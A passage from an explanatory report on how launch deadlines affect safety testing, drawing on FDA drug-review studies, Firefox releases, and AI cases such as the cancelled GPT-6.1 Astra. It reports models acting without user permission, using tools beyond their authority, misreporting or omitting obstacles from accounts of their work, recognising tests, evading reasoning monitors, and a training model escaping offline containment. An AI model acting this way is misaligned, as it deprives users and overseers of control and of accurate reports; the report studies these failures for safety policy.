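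The authors published corrected figures that July. Carpenter admitted that they had left out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The next table compares the share of drugs with a withdrawal or a black box warning before and after the correction. Its odds ratios are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded percentages.

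| Version | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| July 2008, corrected | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | 3.4 |

The link was weaker in the corrected data but didn't disappear. About 13 of the 88 drugs had serious problems, compared with 11 of the 226 in the other group, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.5 to 8. If four of the 13 drugs turned out to belong in the other group, for instance because of a wrong approval date, the shares with serious problems would be about 11% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

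*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered a longer period, also counted safety alerts, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Data on the FDA's advisory committees of outside experts suggested that reviews suffered most in their final stage, when the agency settles a drug's label and decides how to manage its risks.

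Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they used clean data and allowed for such differences, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the original study, so he was partly defending his own agency, although that doesn't make the reanalysis wrong.

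Reviewers can quickly approve a medicine that is obviously safe and useful, but they may argue about a riskier one until the deadline arrives. Drugs approved near the deadline may therefore cause more problems later because they were riskier from the start, even if the deadline had no effect on the quality of the decision.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found more adverse effects from drugs that regulators had approved at the end of a month, in December or before a major holiday. These dates aren't legal deadlines, and holidays don't depend on how risky a drug is. That makes difficult cases a slightly less convincing explanation, though reviewers might also leave those until the end of the year. The result adds some support to the idea that people make worse decisions when they rush to finish by a certain day, but how much worse is very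 uncertain.

### Faster releases of Firefox

Software is closer to AI than medicine is, and in at least one case a much faster release schedule did not let noticeably more faults through. In 2011, Mozilla went from releasing a major version of its Firefox web browser about once a year to releasing one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012), by Foutse Khomh, Tejinder Dhaliwal, Ying Zou and Bram Adams, compared versions from before and after the change.

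Users didn't experience significantly more bugs with the faster releases, and Mozilla fixed bugs more quickly. However, the newer versions tended to crash sooner after a user started them.

When Mozilla sped up its releases to one every six weeks, it also put fewer new features in each version, and a feature that wasn't ready could wait for the next one. After programmers finished adding features, volunteers used early copies of each version for about 12 weeks. Mozilla could still release a version every six weeks because it tested several at once. A short interval between launches therefore doesn't prove that the testing was short.

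The study covers only one program, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of smaller versions. It also provides little evidence about a company that keeps its launch date and all its features and gives its testers whatever time is left.

### What carries over to AI

Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline and the penalty comes quickly, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain, hard to measure and may take years to appear. Managers at an AI company face the same imbalance. If they postpone a keynote launch, the delay will be in the news the next morning, but if a hurried review misses a fault, it may take months before anyone traces the fault back to the review.

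A deadline makes no difference if people would have finished before it. Carpenter and colleagues illustrate this with a university that allows professors at most 30 minutes to mark an essay. A professor who normally takes 15 minutes will carry on as before, while one who normally takes an hour will have to change something. Likewise, it is hard to judge a testing window by its length without knowing how much work the testers had planned. Four weeks may be too short for a model with new abilities, though a week may be plenty for a small update.

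The finding about the last stage of drug reviews also seems relevant to AI. Testers may have finished their work by the time a company's safety committee meets, but someone still has to read the results, question the odd ones and decide on safeguards. GPT-4o's reviewers had to do this at short notice.

The size of the effect in the drug studies can't be applied to AI. A drug company finishes its main clinical trials before it applies for approval, so the FDA's deadline shortens the review of the evidence, not the trials. A fixed launch date for an AI model can shorten the tests themselves, which could do more damage. The FDA is also independent of the drug company, while an AI developer makes the final decision about its own product.

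Mistakes with AI models can be easier to correct than mistakes with drugs. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours, but a drug company can't take back pills that people have already swallowed. The developer loses this advantage if it has published the model for anyone to download, or if the harm happens before anyone notices.

The usual tests can miss a problem however long they run, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, closely monitored use, employees doing real work with the model found unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-launch tests had missed, because OpenAI had designed those tests for models that work for shorter periods.

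Nobody will be able to repeat the drug study with AI models for years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between problem rates of 15% and 5%, a researcher would need about 140 launches with short testing and 140 with long testing. Four developers that each launched 14 models a year would take five years to produce that many, even if the launches split evenly between the two groups. Companies also probably spend longer testing the models that worry them most. Unless the researcher allowed for this, long testing could appear to cause problems.

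## Launch dates that were moved or dropped

A developer can give up a launch date to protect its testing. If it hasn't told anyone the date, it has little reason to announce the delay, so most such decisions probably stay secret. In September 2026, however, OpenAI publicly cancelled a new version of its flagship model and explained what was wrong with it.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October. It was supposed to handle more complicated tasks with less human help. On Monday 28 September, the day before DevDay, the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

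OpenAI's alignment tests had found two faults in the model. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reported that it sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. It was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to misreport what it had and hadn't done. The faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false account of the work may never notice that the model went beyond its instructions.

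GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and avoiding laziness. For example, if a user asks a model to update a spreadsheet and one of the files it needs is locked, a lazy model stops there. A more persistent one might helpfully look for another copy, but it might also look for somebody's password. Training that rewards a model for finishing its tasks can encourage both behaviors.

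GPT-6 Astra had set a high safety standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which an automated reviewer had just refused the model permission for an action. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the refusal. In other tests, the model could attack surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

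Those were OpenAI's own tests, and an outside evaluator's results were less reassuring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach their target through software it trusts. If GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra, it could therefore have fallen slightly short of an excellent result or made an existing problem worse. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, so outsiders can't tell which.

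No public account names the person who decided on the cancellation. Researchers raised the concerns, and Jain explained them to reporters. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, so a senior executive probably approved the cancellation. The company hasn't said whether it followed that procedure.

The October date doesn't seem to have been public before the cancellation. The reports of 28 September attribute it to the Journal, and none mentions an earlier announcement. OpenAI had written on 1 September about large training runs for future versions of Astra, so customers could have known that new versions were coming. But the company had not publicly promised a launch date, unlike Google with Gemini 3.5 Pro.

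OpenAI was also facing bad publicity over a training incident. On 20 September, a model that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they took about two and a half hours to stop the run. According to Mint, OpenAI said the model wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra. But after the incident, the company would have found it hard to defend releasing Astra, which had just failed a test of staying within its authority. The test result and the bad publicity both favoured cancellation, and without internal documents nobody can say whether the test result alone would have led to it.

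On the day of the cancellation, a spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, the next day. OpenAI probably hadn't made it as a replacement, since the larger model wasn't due until October, but it gave developers something new to try at the conference. Customers who needed the most capable model could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old.

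### What had changed by November

OpenAI didn't give a new date when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so customers got an improved Astra 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the day it had chosen.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Developers also paid 20% less per unit of text the model read or wrote.

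Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. The company also expanded its monitoring for models that exceed their authority and strengthened the containment of models during training and testing.

The evidence that the new model behaved better is weaker. In a system card passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, a model that could not reach one of five databases might report on all five without mentioning the problem. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, but we would need the cancelled model's scores to compare them.

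GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. thezvi argues that a model with similar scores under these conditions is probably less safe than the scores suggest. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the cancelled model.

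### Delays for safety and delays for governments

In 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the launch of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Sam Altman first moved it from early summer to later in the summer because researchers wanted to add something new. On 11 July, days before the revised date, he postponed it again for more safety tests. He didn't know how long they would take, and pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the model back once people had downloaded it.

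OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August, 25 days after that second postponement. It also published tests of a version of the larger model that it had fine-tuned to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI said that even this version didn't reach the "High" level. In April, the Financial Times' sources had complained that the company wasn't doing this kind of test on its newest models.

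Much less is known about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited it while suggesting that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. He had an obvious reason to mention it, since it supported his case that companies can be trusted to wait when necessary. Meta announced Muse Wonder Full in October, but it isn't clear whether this was the delayed model.

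OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request over national security concerns, according to Asianet Newsable. Users approved by the White House had a preview in the meantime. Axios' source said the administration approved a broad launch after further testing and meetings with the company. According to another account, the government gave a clearance on 26 June, so it may have approved the launch in stages. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

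On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a government export control order led the company to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The government lifted the restrictions around the beginning of July, after Anthropic had added safeguards, so customers were without the models for about three weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that it said performed nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8.

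| Model | Reason | Was the planned date public? | What customers could use meanwhile | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor alignment results | Apparently not | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 17–47 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | More safety tests | Only roughly | OpenAI's other models, but not as downloads | About three weeks, after an earlier delay |
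| Meta's Muse | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Earlier Muse models | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | Government request | Unknown | Older GPT models | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 | Government order | Already launched | Claude Opus 4.8, then also Sonnet 5 | About three weeks |

In every case, the company had other models to offer. This makes a delay less damaging, as it did for Apple when it sold its phones without the new Siri, but having a substitute isn't enough to prevent a rushed launch. OpenAI had a fallback ready for GPT-4o, and employees still complained that the company had hurried the testing.

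A test result clearly mattered for GPT-6.1 Astra. But Altman postponed the open-weight model to run more tests, without reporting that it had failed any, and the government hasn't published the findings behind its two interventions. The open-weight case shows that a company can move a launch it has already announced. Altman had promised a season rather than a day, which must have made the launch easier to move.

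Outside pressure was strong in at least three of the four 2026 cases but weak in July 2025, when OpenAI delayed its open-weight model. Unlike the others, OpenAI couldn't withdraw that model once it was released, so a mistake would have been permanent. These five cases can't show how often developers put safety before a launch date, because outsiders can't count the dates that companies moved in secret or the warnings they overruled.

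### Separating the event from the launch

A company can avoid committing to a launch date by announcing a model without one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's abilities and safeguards in detail but said only that the model would be available "soon". By then, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI announced its conclusion that the safeguards were good enough for release before it announced a launch date.

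However, the launch came only two days later, and in the same post OpenAI had said it was carrying out a new wave of red-teaming. The testers may have finished in that time, or the company may have considered the remaining tests unnecessary for the launch. A date kept from the public can also still put pressure on staff, who may know it.

Managers can better resist that pressure if they write down pass criteria before they choose a date. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra ["didn't quite meet the bar"]. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also reports that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. But a company can lower an unwritten bar when a conference is near, perhaps without noticing.

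A useful criterion gives both the number of tests and the acceptable failure rate. If a model stays within its instructions in all of 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit falls to about 0.3%. If a manager requires "no failures" but doesn't set the number of tests, testers can pass the model quickly by running only a few.

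A developer can also count the testing window forward from the day the final checkpoint arrives:

launch date = arrival of the final checkpoint + testing window.

Suppose a company has a conference on 20 May, wants five weeks of testing and expects the checkpoint on 15 April. If the checkpoint arrives on 29 April, the earliest launch date becomes 3 June. The company can still demonstrate the model on 20 May, as long as it doesn't promise that people can use it that day.

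The company also needs a rule for how much to retest when engineers change the model during testing. If they change it on day 20, restarting all five weeks would discourage small, sensible fixes, but repeating no tests would leave the final version partly untested. The testers could list beforehand which tests to repeat after each kind of change. Under this approach, customers and partners can't make firm plans until late in the process, so it would hardly work for a phone maker that has to install the model at the factory.

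### How long should defenders have a head start?

Staged release also ties a launch less closely to an event. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long the first stage should last for a model that is good at finding security flaws. Such a model helps defenders repair software and criminals attack it.

In the game, the developer moves first and chooses how many weeks defenders have the model before attackers get it. Zero weeks means a public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides. Defenders and attackers then compete over the same flaws, and each side tries one action a week.

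Defenders have a longer job than attackers. They must find the flaw, write and test a fix, release it, and then wait for users to install it. In the calibration, installation takes about nine weeks. Attackers only need to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Once a fix is out, they can also study it to learn where the flaw was.

Each action has a certain chance of success per week, which depends on the AI model. If the chance is κ, the action takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Claude Mythos Preview, the paper estimates a 31% chance of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of writing the attack. An attacker with that model therefore needs about

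1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks.

A defender with the same model needs about 10.2 weeks to find the flaw and to write, test and release a fix, so the attacker is usually ready first. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's average rises to 11.7 weeks, which makes the race roughly even. These averages are for a single flaw and exclude attackers who learn from the fix.

When attackers and defenders in the simulation both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defenders' overall result barely changes. The defenders benefit mainly from having a better model than the attackers.

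The developer weighs this benefit against the cost of waiting:

developer's payoff = defenders' welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay).

For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws that attackers and defenders compete over, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, it improves their result by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage an attack does in a week if nobody has installed the repair. The developer loses 1.2 units by waiting but still has a net gain. Attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

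The recommended head start of 24 weeks is a rough estimate. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. Five AI-simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly success rates from test results and other evidence. Landolt and colleagues randomly varied these estimates 150 times for each of four new models. A head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, but its length varied a lot.

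The developer's cost of delay matters more, because no public data could establish its value. Landolt and colleagues chose a value from the range in which the best option is neither to release immediately nor to wait as long as possible. As the cost rises, the best head start gets shorter. The game also assumes that the developer cares about the defenders' losses as much as the defenders do. A company that cared only about its own revenue would release the model to everyone at once.

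Some assumptions make the attackers stronger or weaker than real ones. The game assumes they only want to cause as much damage as possible, although real criminals also have costs. It also lets defenders see exactly how far an attack has progressed, which real defenders usually can't. And it includes only one developer. If a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone in week five, the defenders lose most of their advantage however long the first company waits.

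The argument for giving defenders some head start is still good, and experience supports it. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. OpenAI, by comparison, planned to widen access to GPT-6 Astra within days. This is less reckless than the 24-week figure makes it look, because OpenAI gives the fuller capabilities to a smaller group and the version for ordinary users refuses advanced hacking requests. Defenders keep their advantage for as long as users can't get around those refusals.

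### What the law requires on launch day

None of the four main sets of rules gives a minimum number of days for testing.

| Rules | What must exist on launch day | Minimum testing time |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published report on the model; large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and have a published safety framework | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar documents from large developers | None |
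| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | A safety framework and a report to the AI Office, which can be up to 15 business days late in some cases | None; 20 business days is an example, not a requirement |
| US federal testing before release | Nothing; developers may offer access for up to 30 days | None |

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card. A launch like that would be much riskier under SB 53, which has no general exception for products labelled as previews. The law does exempt access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so developers could argue that some small trials are exempt.

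The law can affect launch dates indirectly, because a large developer must follow its own published safety framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If the framework requires a certain test before launch, a developer that skips it to launch in time for a keynote risks that penalty. A developer can avoid this risk by committing to very little in the framework, or by changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is also tiny for a company that sells billions of dollars' worth of AI services.

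New York's law, as amended in 2026, follows California's closely. It wasn't yet in force for any of the launches described here.

Trump's testing order gives federal agencies no veto, but within six weeks of his signing it, the government had delayed GPT-5.6 with a request and used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. A developer planning a U.S. launch therefore has to consider what officials might do as well as what the order allows.

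In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed "release gate regulation", under which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model could launch. They could also require more testing, stronger safeguards or further training. A company then couldn't safely promise a launch date until it had permission. But if the regulator had a deadline, it might rush decisions as that deadline approached, as critics say the FDA did with new drugs.

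### Exceptions for a rival's launch

Some developers allow themselves to relax their safety requirements if a competitor is less careful. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards would then prevent less harm, because criminals could get the same dangerous help from another company. Under the conditions it sets, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't add meaningfully to that risk, publicly announce the change to its safeguards, and still protect its model better than the rival does.

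The argument works best when the two models are nearly identical in what they can do and who can use them. It is weaker if the rival's model is expensive, hard to get or slightly less capable. The conditions also don't completely prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose a company's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and its rival launches with 5. The company could drop to 6 and still be the more careful of the two. If the rival responds by dropping to 3, the company can drop again.

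Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research on the newest models.

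Neither company's exception mentions conferences or launch dates, and a rival's keynote wouldn't meet OpenAI's conditions, which require the rival to release a dangerous model. But the exceptions can remove a reason to delay a launch. If a safeguard needs another month of work and a competitor has just launched without one, managers can ask whether they still need to finish it, and the people who decide may also want to launch that week.
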